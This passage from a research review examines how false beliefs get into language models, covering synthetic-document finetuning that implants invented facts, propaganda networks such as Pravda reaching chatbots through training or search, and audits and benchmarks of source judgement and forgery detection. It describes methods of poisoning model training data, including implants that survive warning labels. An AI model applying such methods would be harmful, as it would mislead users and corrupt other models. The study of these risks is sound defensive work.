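Their main method is synthetic document finetuning. For each of 24 false claims, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers further trained a finished chatbot, usually Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, on those documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some of the claims were about events, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others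 were technical but plausible, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues tested the depth of each belief in three ways. First, they gave the model tasks that didn't mention the false claim but would have different answers if the model relied on it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they tested whether the belief held up when challenged. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Third, they used probes, which are simple classifiers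 that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is processing a true or a false statement.

The plausible claims passed almost all of these tests. The models used them in unrelated tasks, defended them in debate, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponents to accept them. Longer reasoning didn't help, because models that started from the false claim rarely abandoned it. The blatant claims were less robust. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

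The standard probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe picked out most of the implanted claims, but it missed every claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about earlier events. Like the claims it missed, forged news is usually recent, specific and not absurd.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a claim's source affects how strongly a model believes it. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to famous people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and found that the attribution made no difference. The International Burke Institute's borrowed professors may therefore do more to influence readers and search rankings than to change what a model learns in training. But all the documents in the experiment agreed, so it did not test whether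 a model favors a respectable source over a dubious one when the two conflict.

In the other experiment, each document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer version of the notice also listed which parts were false. The notices reduced models' belief only in the blatant claims. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily recognised them as false, yet training on them implanted the plausible claims about as well as it did without the notices. The confessions in the bixonimania preprints may therefore have offered little protection in training, even though a careful reader would find them decisive.

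### How a few web pages differ from 40,000 documents

These results do not show that a few forged pages in a crawl would implant a belief. In the same study, belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' experiment used a similar amount, one or two million tokens per comparison. The bixonimania texts known to have existed by the end of 2024 were a couple of blog posts, two preprints and a few lines in a journal article. A generous estimate of their total length is 20,000 tokens, which is 2% of one million.

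The conditions were also unusually favourable. Half of the finetuning text was about a single claim, no document contradicted it, and this training came last. These conditions rarely hold for a forged page in a web crawl.

The Pravda network's English site had about 40,000 articles in Common Crawl, spread across many stories, whereas Slocum and colleagues used that many documents for one claim. The invented phone call appeared on only about twenty Pravda sites, and much of the network's output is the same item in translation. Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrases of one text were enough to make a model give the false answer to a direct question, but that the model used a claim in wider reasoning far more when the documents varied. If that carries over to pretraining, a network that mostly copies would teach models to repeat a story when asked but not to use it in wider reasoning.

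Text in a model's prompt affects it differently from text it was trained on. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The unmodified model treated them as its own knowledge in only 9% of its answers to simple questions. When it went along with a fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. Versions finetuned on 10,000 documents about a claim asserted it as their own knowledge and held to it better when challenged. Such finetuning also made models worse in general at telling real things from invented ones, such as real places from Hogwarts.

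If this result holds for larger models, a chatbot that finds a false claim through search is therefore in a better position than one that has the claim in its weights. The chatbot that searched can name the source and may still have contrary information in its weights. Audits can test whether chatbots use these advantages.

### Why the audits disagree

Audits ask working chatbots questions based on known false claims and count the bad answers. Published rates range from 5% to about 70%. The 5% figure comes from *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a response to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard had reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. According to The Daily Declaration (2025), seven of the ten chatbots cited the network's articles.

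Demos, a British think tank, used material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and that the EU and the US have sanctioned. According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 16.6% of answers served the propaganda in some way. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, puts the number of answers at 3,000. The results were better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, and much worse in GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). (GDI is the Global Disinformation Index, which rates the risk of disinformation on websites.)

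| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten leading chatbots | False claims from the Pravda network; full list unpublished | Answers that repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 13 yes-or-no questions, each asked eight times per chatbot | Answers that confirmed the claim | 5% of 416 |
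| Demos, 2026 | One model each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral | 50 claims from ten articles, in English, French and German | Answers that endorsed a claim, repeated it uncritically or treated the outlet as a legitimate voice | 16.6% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude | 30 questions on 15 claims, half neutral and half assuming the claim | Answers that debunked the claim from beginning to end | About 75% |
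| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Claims from Kremlin-aligned sites with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% of 128 each |

Much of the spread comes from how the audits score answers. GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence, noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and said it could find no independent confirmation. GDI's definition counts that answer as repeating the claim, though many editors would accept it. When the models repeated a claim, GDI found that Claude stated it as plain fact 28% of the time and Mistral 48%. Given their repetition rates of 70% and 71%, that is about 20% and 34% of all answers, which is much closer to the other audits' results.

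NPR was also strict about what counted as a debunk. An answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately somewhere in the body, and reach the right conclusion. One question concerned a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR counted such answers as failures, although they contained a useful warning.

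Even NewsGuard's own figures need careful reading. In its June 2025 round, NewsGuard (2025) found false information in 28% of 330 answers and no real answer in another 12%. It combined these into a "fail rate" of 40%, although a chatbot that declines to answer has not spread false information. Alyukov and colleagues object that, for the 33% figure, NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its coding rules, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

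The wording of the questions matters too. NewsGuard usually asks about each claim neutrally, then in a way that assumes it is true, and then as a malicious user who wants help spreading it. A chatbot that obeys the malicious user shows weak safeguards, but it may not have been misled about the facts. NPR left out the malicious prompts but did ask leading questions. When it asked the six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, none of them was fooled.

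The choice of models raises the Demos result. Demos tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model that OpenAI offered only to developers and has since retired, and Mistral Small 3.2, without the tools in Mistral's own products. The OpenAI model cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to army warehouses. A further 30.9% of answers discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions. Counting those answers raises the result from about one in six to nearly one in two.

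### Questions that reliable sources have not covered

The second-largest difference between the audits, after scoring, is what they asked about. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever unreliable ones have written. An invented event starts out as a data void, because newspapers do not usually report that something failed to happen. GDI chose all its questions from data voids, whereas NPR asked about claims that had all spread widely enough for NewsGuard to fact-check each one.

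In GDI's test, Mistral's answers about Volnoye also varied over eight attempts. At different times it found no evidence for the claim, repeated it with a warning, repeated it without comment, and stated it as fact. With so little information available, the answer seems to have depended on which pages the search returned and on chance in the model's word choice.

Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds of question to test the role of data voids. Three questions were on broad topics that major media have covered at length, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard, and five closely followed stories that only Pravda sites had published, such as one about 13 Pentagon-run laboratories in Armenia. Chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 of the 416 answers, none of them to a broad question. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the Pravda network when better sources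 are missing, not because the network has "groomed" them by flooding the web with text for models to learn.

Their evidence explains the citations better than the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the study's 21 answers that confirmed a false claim (13.5% of its answers at each of the two locations), but it never cited a Pravda site. Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so most of the false answers must have come from other websites, the models' weights, or guessing. Gemini may well have been guessing, because its answers to the same question differed 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots.

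Data voids don't fully explain the low 5% rate either, since ten of the thirteen questions were narrow. But several of those were variations on famous stories. A chatbot that finds nothing on 13 laboratories in Armenia can still find many articles debunking the general story about American biological weapons near Russia, whereas no such articles exist for Volnoye.

The dispute over grooming is partly about intent. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the Pravda network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi says propagandists exploit these voids (Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*). Both can be right, because a network that republishes everything will fill many voids without looking for them. The chatbot's answer is the same whether or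 not the network targeted the void.

The Demos report's evidence of intent is also weak. The foundation's pages have a setting that lets search engines show excerpts of any length, and the researchers treated it as a sign of deliberate targeting. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post about the report, points out that a common WordPress plugin adds this setting automatically and that Demos's own page has it too.

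### Search or memory?

Most of the evidence from audits concerns retrieval. In the NPR test, every chatbot had access to the web, and the false claims first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, too late to be in much of the training data. GDI's models also searched the web. Demos's Miller describes the method at issue as one that works "on the live web", without changing the model. The flyingpenguin post correctly objects that Demos never ruled out memory from training, but answers that cite particular articles are more likely to come from a search. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web versions and asked for links, so the answers they received may mix retrieval with memory from training.

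In some cases, AI tools can only have picked up false claims through search rather than training. On 20 October 2026, a fake video appeared that accused a Texas candidate for the US Senate of misconduct. Less than two weeks later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated the video's claims.

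beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* describes a NewsGuard audit in which chatbots answered 18% of questions falsely in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they began to search the web. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, so nearly half of the overall increase could reflect chatbots answering questions they would once have declined.

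Operators can try blocking sites from retrieval, but models can still encounter the same claims elsewhere. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK, according to The Decoder. GDI tested Claude with and without a blocklist of 191 sites. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers drew on those sites in their search results, and with it only one did. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34, though the sample is too small to be conclusive.

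Citation rates alone can mislead, because a chatbot may cite a bad source either to support its claim or to rebut it. Chinese state media had spread inflated figures for a petition against Taiwan's president. When NPR tested ChatGPT, it replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. In a separate test by NewsGuard, Copilot supported the claim with an article from AmigoNews.net, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that four chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of their answers, but some of those citations may have accompanied a rebuttal.

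The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a test by the Institute of the Estonian Language of what models have learned in training. The institute asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives in English, Estonian and Russian. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) confirms that the models had no web search or other outside help. Scores ran from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5. Anthropic's Claude models took the top places, and Mistral's were in the bottom third.

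The judge was itself a Claude model, which could favour answers in its own style, although disinformation experts had checked its scoring. A low score also doesn't prove that propaganda in the corpus caused it, since models differ in their post-training too. Still, Mistral's models did poorly both here, without search, and in GDI's audit, with search, so their weakness probably doesn't come only from what their search engine returns.

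A *Nature* study that NPR describes provides evidence that state media shape models through training. Models answered the same questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. Where a government controls most of what is published in a language, critical text is scarce, which leaves a data void in the training corpus much like the data voids that affect web search. But these texts are mostly ordinary state media published under their own names, as in DFRLab's RT example, not forgeries.

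Training data can also counter false claims. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found with colleagues that models may do much better on false claims once fact-checking articles about those claims enter the training data. A few such articles could be the only texts in the corpus that contradict an invented story.

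## Can models tell reliable sources from unreliable ones?

A fact-checking article can protect a model against an invented story, but the model could also discount the story because it comes from a poor source. That takes several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. It might rate the *Herald* above a rumour site when asked to compare them, give the *Herald*'s lead figures more weight when answering a question using pages from both, or notice that an interview under the *Herald*'s name is a forgery.

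A developer who uses a model to screen a training corpus needs it to rate sources or spot forgeries, whereas a chatbot that searches the web has to act on such judgements while it writes. Most experiments put the documents in the prompt, so their results apply more to retrieval than to training. Slocum and colleagues' experiment with warning notices suggests that recognising a false document may not help at all in training.

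### Copying from sources that the model rates poorly

In *The SMeL Test* (SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models act on their own view of a source. They invented 600 government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could know about them from training. They had GPT-4o write documents about them in the styles of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and an unattributed conspiracy tract. Each document carried a matching web address and appeared among unrelated web pages. In the prompt, they told the model being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

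| Task | What counted as an error | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question when only an unreliable document has the answer | Answering instead of abstaining | 99–100% | 96–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Answer a question when a reliable and an unreliable document give different figures | Anything but the reliable document's figure | 10–34% | 1–7% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
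| Summarise a subject from one reliable and one unreliable document | Using the unreliable document's fact | 20–79% | 24–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

The ranges cover different pairings of sources. When the only answer came from a bad source, every model in the study had an error rate above 35%, and most repeated the bad source's answer nearly every time. The scoring is strict, since an answer that attributed the figure to a fan fiction site would apparently still count as an error. But the models were explicitly allowed to answer "I don't know", and most hardly ever did.

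When asked separately, all of these models could identify the better sources. They also did far better when a reliable document was available, so they evidently made some use of the difference in reliability. But a model can lose track of that difference, as Gemini did in one summary. Its written reasoning began by classifying a fan fiction story as creative writing that needed corroboration. Gemini found none, but its summary still named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story.

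Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do better on all three tasks. Their figures support this clearly only when two documents conflict. When the only source was a bad one, o3 and o4-mini failed about as often as GPT-4o, and o3's summaries used unreliable facts more often than GPT-4o's did. Reasoning seems to help a model choose a better source when there is one, but not to avoid using a bad source when it is the only one available, as in a data void.

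### How much reliability changes an answer

The contrast between Britannica and fan fiction is extreme. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) uses real news sites instead. Its benchmark, Learn2Discern, pairs 132 sites with 4,248 questions that have numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The sites' reliability ratings combine several existing rating systems. A model first answers from memory, then answers again after reading that one of the sites gives a certain figure. That figure is the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The researchers ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models.

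They define source discernment as a rank correlation:

source discernment = ρ(|P₁ − P₂|, R)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the model's first and second answers, so |P₁ − P₂| is the size of the update, and R is the site's reliability. The correlation ρ is 1 if the most reliable sites always produce the largest updates, and 0 if reliability makes no difference. With a plain prompt, the 13 models scored between 0.019 and 0.06.

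A correlation across such different questions could hide a real effect, because an update on a country's population will be far larger than one on a percentage. But the researchers also compared updates on the same question with the same degree of error, and the more reliable site produced the larger update only 51–52% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. A site's popularity mattered slightly more than its reliability (0.07 against 0.03), though neither mattered much.

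In one variation, the prompt told the model to rate the site's reliability before answering again. This gave three correlations:

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's ratings and the outside ratings, site by site | 0.41 |
| The size of the update and the model's own rating | 0.46 |
| The size of the update and the outside rating | 0.089 |

The models had a fair but imperfect idea of which sites were reliable (0.41), and they followed their own ratings to some extent (0.46). The overall correlation is low (0.089) partly because errors in rating and errors in applying the ratings add up. But if reliability affected the updates only through the models' ratings, one would expect a correlation of roughly 0.41 × 0.46 ≈ 0.19, twice the observed figure.

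Averaging may explain part of the difference, since the 0.41 compares whole sites and the other two figures compare single trials. Another possible reason is that the model rated the site in the same step in which it saw the site's claim. If the claim looked wrong, the model may have both marked the site down and updated less. The 0.46 would then partly reflect how plausible the claim was rather than what the model knew about the site.

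The experiment also made reliable sites wrong as often as unreliable ones, so ignoring both was correct when a model already had the right answer. A perfect score is therefore unrealistic, but this design doesn't justify a score near zero. The prompt's wording, which presented each claim as something the user had heard, doesn't justify one either. When the researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed what the site said, source discernment stayed about the same.

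The models in this study were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions of Gemini Flash, seven OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, Mixtral 8x7B and two Qwen2.5 models. GPT-5, the most capable of them, was released in August 2025. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims and away from false ones, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

### What newer models do with a track record

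Results on later models are much more varied. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two invented sources disagreed and the prompt listed how often each had been right before. They asked which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which of the two claims the model would support. They then swapped the records and measured the change:

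Δ = Pr(model picks B | B's source has the better record) − Pr(model picks B | A's source has the better record)

A model that always follows the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the records scores zero. The researchers also varied whether the reports were based on separate evidence.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of separate evidence |
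|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models could identify the better record, but they ranged from relying on it entirely to ignoring it. Laundering exploits the weakness shown in the last column by making one party's claim look like several independent reports. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to separate evidence, while GPT-6 Sol barely responded, perhaps because it had already chosen based on the records.

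These tests are easier than the real task because the prompt stated each source's record and where its evidence came from, and a web page reveals neither. The test also has no correct answer, so a score of zero isn't strictly a mistake. The way models weigh sources can still change. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, the effect of the records was 39 and 47 points higher with an explicit rule about how to weigh evidence than with a structured list of the same evidence.

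A good record can also lead models to trust a source on subjects where that record means little. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the records of two villagers who had forecast river levels for twenty weeks. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. Five of the models then gave 18 to 30 points more credence, on a 100-point scale, to the better forecaster's explanations of unrelated events, for instance that a recurring fever came from conditions in the goat pens. They gave almost no extra credence to the better forecaster's explanations involving spirits.

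A source that is accurate on one subject isn't necessarily reliable on another. If a website's accuracy on one subject makes models more likely to rely on its claims about others, a forger could publish accurate, easily checked reports to make a false one more likely to be accepted. The International Burke Institute's copied scholarship could have this effect, although nobody has shown that it made any model more likely to rely on the site.

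### Names, logos and repeated copies

Outside such experiments, a model has to judge a source mainly by its name. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026; *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) gave twelve models pairs of articles with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences that were similar across models. The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When they swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices largely followed the names. Instructing the models not to favour any source made little difference. The models were mostly small ones, such as GPT-4.1 Mini.

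Preferring well-known outlets may be sensible on average, but it also benefits anyone who can imitate one. Khan and colleagues found that models treat an outlet's name, web address and social media accounts alike as long as they look similar. The imitation *Herald* would therefore need only an address that resembles the real one. Khan and colleagues note this risk of impersonation but did not test an attack.

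The effect also appears in models that read images. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed such models screenshots of news articles, changing only the name at the top of the page, and measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" when asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave "yes" a probability of about 99.8% for the New York Times and 1% for the National Enquirer (log-odds against "no" of 6.32 and −4.59). Its ranking of eight outlets closely matched a professional rating service's (a correlation of 0.88), but the model overrated the Daily Mail.

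A respected name also outweighed warning signs in the article, such as missing sources, by a factor of about 1.8. Liao and Cao regard this as a failure of reliability. But the question was about the news source, not the article, so it partly called for an answer based on the name.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting facts about invented people and places, attributed to made-up sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and preferred both to private individuals and social media accounts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, though, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it applied. Repeated copies of a claim can also outweigh the reputation of a source that contradicts it.

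The researchers then gave the models conflicting facts from a government agency and social media accounts in three ways, and found that the models responded to repeated text rather than to the number of sources behind it. When two accounts each posted the same table of facts, every model switched to the accounts' version, and the average preference shifted by 34 points. The shift was only 6 points when a single table named both accounts, but 30 points when one account's table appeared twice.

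This favours a network like Pravda, and removing duplicates from the search results would catch only some of its copies. Schuster and colleagues also retrained a small model to give the same answer whether or not a text appears twice. The retraining, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept most of the model's original preferences.

Knowing the right answer gives a model only limited protection against misleading text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, picked 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%.

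### Why high scores on fake-news datasets mislead

Developers might prefer to train a separate classifier to detect false articles, and many studies report that such classifiers are more than 98% accurate. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined ISOT, a dataset that many of these studies used. It contains 21,417 real articles, all from the Reuters news agency, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. No publisher appears in both groups.

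Verma measured performance with F1, a score that reaches 1 when a classifier flags every fake and nothing else. A classifier given only each article's topic label scored 1.000, because the real and fake articles had entirely different labels. Without the topic labels, a simple word-based classifier scored 0.9935. Verma then removed duplicate articles and the word "Reuters", which appears in 99% of the real articles, and the score fell only to 0.9814. Even without the thousand most predictive words, the score was 0.926. Those words included "said" and the days of the week, which are typical of Reuters, and "video", "featured image" and "Getty", which are typical of the websites.

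Verma describes each document as a combination of the publisher's style and the content that makes the story true or false. In the ISOT fake-news dataset, style almost determines the label, so a classifier can do well without using the content.

Performance collapsed when style no longer matched the label. DistilBERT, a small neural network, scored 0.9993 on a random sample of ISOT. When trained on some topics and tested on others, it labelled almost everything fake and scored 0.26. It scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics, so a developer who ran only that check would have missed the problem. Classifiers trained on ISOT also did poorly on short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Given one false and one true statement, they scored the false one as more suspect 54–57% of the time, against 50% by chance. The statements average 18 words and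 the articles 415, so the difference in length may explain part of this failure.

Laundering gives a false claim a respectable style, so a classifier that relies on style will pass it. Such a classifier would learn to associate truth with the style of the water company's paper, which a public relations agency wrote to read like the work of a research institute, and to associate fakes with the style of an amateur's blog, even when the blog's report is accurate. To fix this, the training data would have to include true and false articles from the same publisher, such as retracted stories alongside sound ones. More data of the same kind or a larger classifier won't fix it.

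Chatbots may have a similar weakness. Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that language models tell sources apart mainly by superficial style, because they train on text without labels of origin. They repeated their conflicting-documents task with 413 pairs of real and fake articles from ISOT, and inserted a harmless contradictory detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into each pair. Both articles now read like news, and error rates rose from 20% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 9% to 24% for Gemini. But nearly all of Gemini's errors were "I don't know", which is a defensible answer to a question about such a detail.

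### Recognising a forgery

Fabricated statistics are the kind of forgery with the best evidence so far. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on workplace chats in which four sources gave different estimates. One source's statistics were sometimes impossible. For example, an analyst reported that 75% of 2,400 customers had stayed, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The correct width for a sample of that size is about

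2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The reported interval is 0.06 points wide, nearly sixty times too narrow.

When the researchers showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six nearly always found the flaw. They found a subtler flaw, in a marketing example, in at most 23% of reviews. All six also criticised every valid claim, so a developer who discarded whatever they criticised would lose all the valid claims.

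In the group chats, the models rarely used this skill. Pradhan and Goley scored a model's reliance on the dissenting source as

(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the dissenter's figure and c is the average of the others. A score of 0 means that the model stayed with the others, and 1 means that it adopted the dissenter's figure. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 when the statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. Across the six models, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method brought about 74% of the extra influence that valid statistics did.

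Even when the three Claude models questioned an impossible figure in their reasoning, they backed its source 48–96% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. A checklist of the exact errors to look for made some models rely less on impossible statistics, but usually less on valid ones too. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. That slightly overstates the effect on Claude Opus 4.5, whose reliance fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones. Writing such a checklist also requires knowing in advance what the forger got wrong.

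In *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models*, Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs that check whether the details in an official document are plausible and consistent with one another. The programs worked, but checks of this kind can catch a forgery only if the forger's mistakes make its details implausible or inconsistent.

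Authorship analysis tests whether the same person wrote two texts. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), it is less accurate on short texts and on texts by several writers, and language models can imitate a writer well enough to reduce its accuracy further. It also needs genuine writing by the supposed author for comparison, which doesn't exist for an invented author such as Lazljiv Izgubljenovic.

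For old texts, the closest test is in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past. The paper describes a classifier trained to separate 29,000 genuine passages from language models' imitations of writing from the same period. The classifier was 88% accurate, and 90% accurate on imitations by models it had not seen before. The paper advises against giving this measure much weight, because fine-tuning a model seems to improve its score fairly easily, and a forger could do the same.

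Even without such a forger, 88% accuracy is too low for screening an archive. Suppose one document in a thousand is an imitation and the classifier is right 88% of the time on both imitations and genuine documents. Among 1,000 documents, it would flag about 120 genuine ones and probably the one imitation, so fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would be imitations.

Published tests of current models on actual historical forgeries are hard to find, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one. Famous forgeries would make a poor test because a model could identify them from memory without being able to detect forgeries in general. A model that calls the Hitler Diaries fake, for example, was probably trained on accounts of the 1983 scandal. A fair test would need forgeries that experts have exposed but hardly anyone has written about, mixed with genuine documents from the same archive.

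## Do models learn better judgement if training shows them where texts come from?

Developers could label each document with its source, so that the model sees this information alongside the text and doesn't have to guess it from the style. The obvious label is the web address, because crawlers already record it for every page.

A source label could affect learning because training rewards prediction. Suppose many other documents in the corpus repeat the claims found at one web address but contradict those found at another. Learning the first site's claims helps a model predict other text, while learning the second site's claims makes its predictions worse. Training could therefore change how much the model learns from each new page from a site, as well as what the model knows. Researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model in effect learns how to learn, though the training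 wasn't designed to teach that.

### Tags with a track record

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect in Pythia, a small open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers gave each of 4,000 famous people a random string as an alias and wrote six questions about each person, such as their occupation and nationality. Separate documents defined the aliases. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source of the definition. The experiment used two tags, both random strings that meant nothing to the model at the start.

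In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and questions together. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers (if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen"), while definitions with the other tag never did. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag.

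The model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, but the tag changed how much it used a statement to answer questions. A test of whether a model can recite a text, like the one DFRLab ran on RT's article, would therefore miss this kind of difference.

The researchers' main explanation concerns gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the model's error on a given text the fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. After one step of size η on a definition, the error on a related question changes by approximately

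ΔL(question) ≈ −η ∇L(definition) · ∇L(question)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the model's answer. If they are at right angles, the model memorises the definition but its answer stays the same. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradients before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, and found them more closely aligned for the reliable tag. They could not establish what causes the alignment.

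In another version, the tags were only partly reliable. When a tag was right half the time, the model ignored it and judged each definition by whether it fitted the other evidence. When the tag was right 95% of the time, it outweighed that evidence. The model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true ones with the bad tag, even though its training questions contradicted the false ones. Forgers would therefore have a strong incentive to get the good tag onto their own texts.

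The researchers also tested a third tag that the model had never seen before. When they asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions under the new tag than under the reliable one. They had no explanation for this, and the reliable tag did better when they ran both stages as one. The model may have mostly learned to discount the unreliable tag. If so, a propagandist could escape a bad record by moving to a new web domain, and all the Pravda domains that the American Sunlight Project examined were new.

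The effect first became noticeable in models of 1 billion parameters and grew with size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in other models, including a 7-billion-parameter Llama. But all their datasets were artificial, and the effect was weak in the one language model they trained from scratch.

### Two invented news sources

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, used a much larger but now old model, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They invented 60 chatbots and had two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, describe each one differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, each of which agreed with one of the two news sources. For the other 20, the training text contained only the conflicting reports, and the researchers asked the model what those chatbots did.

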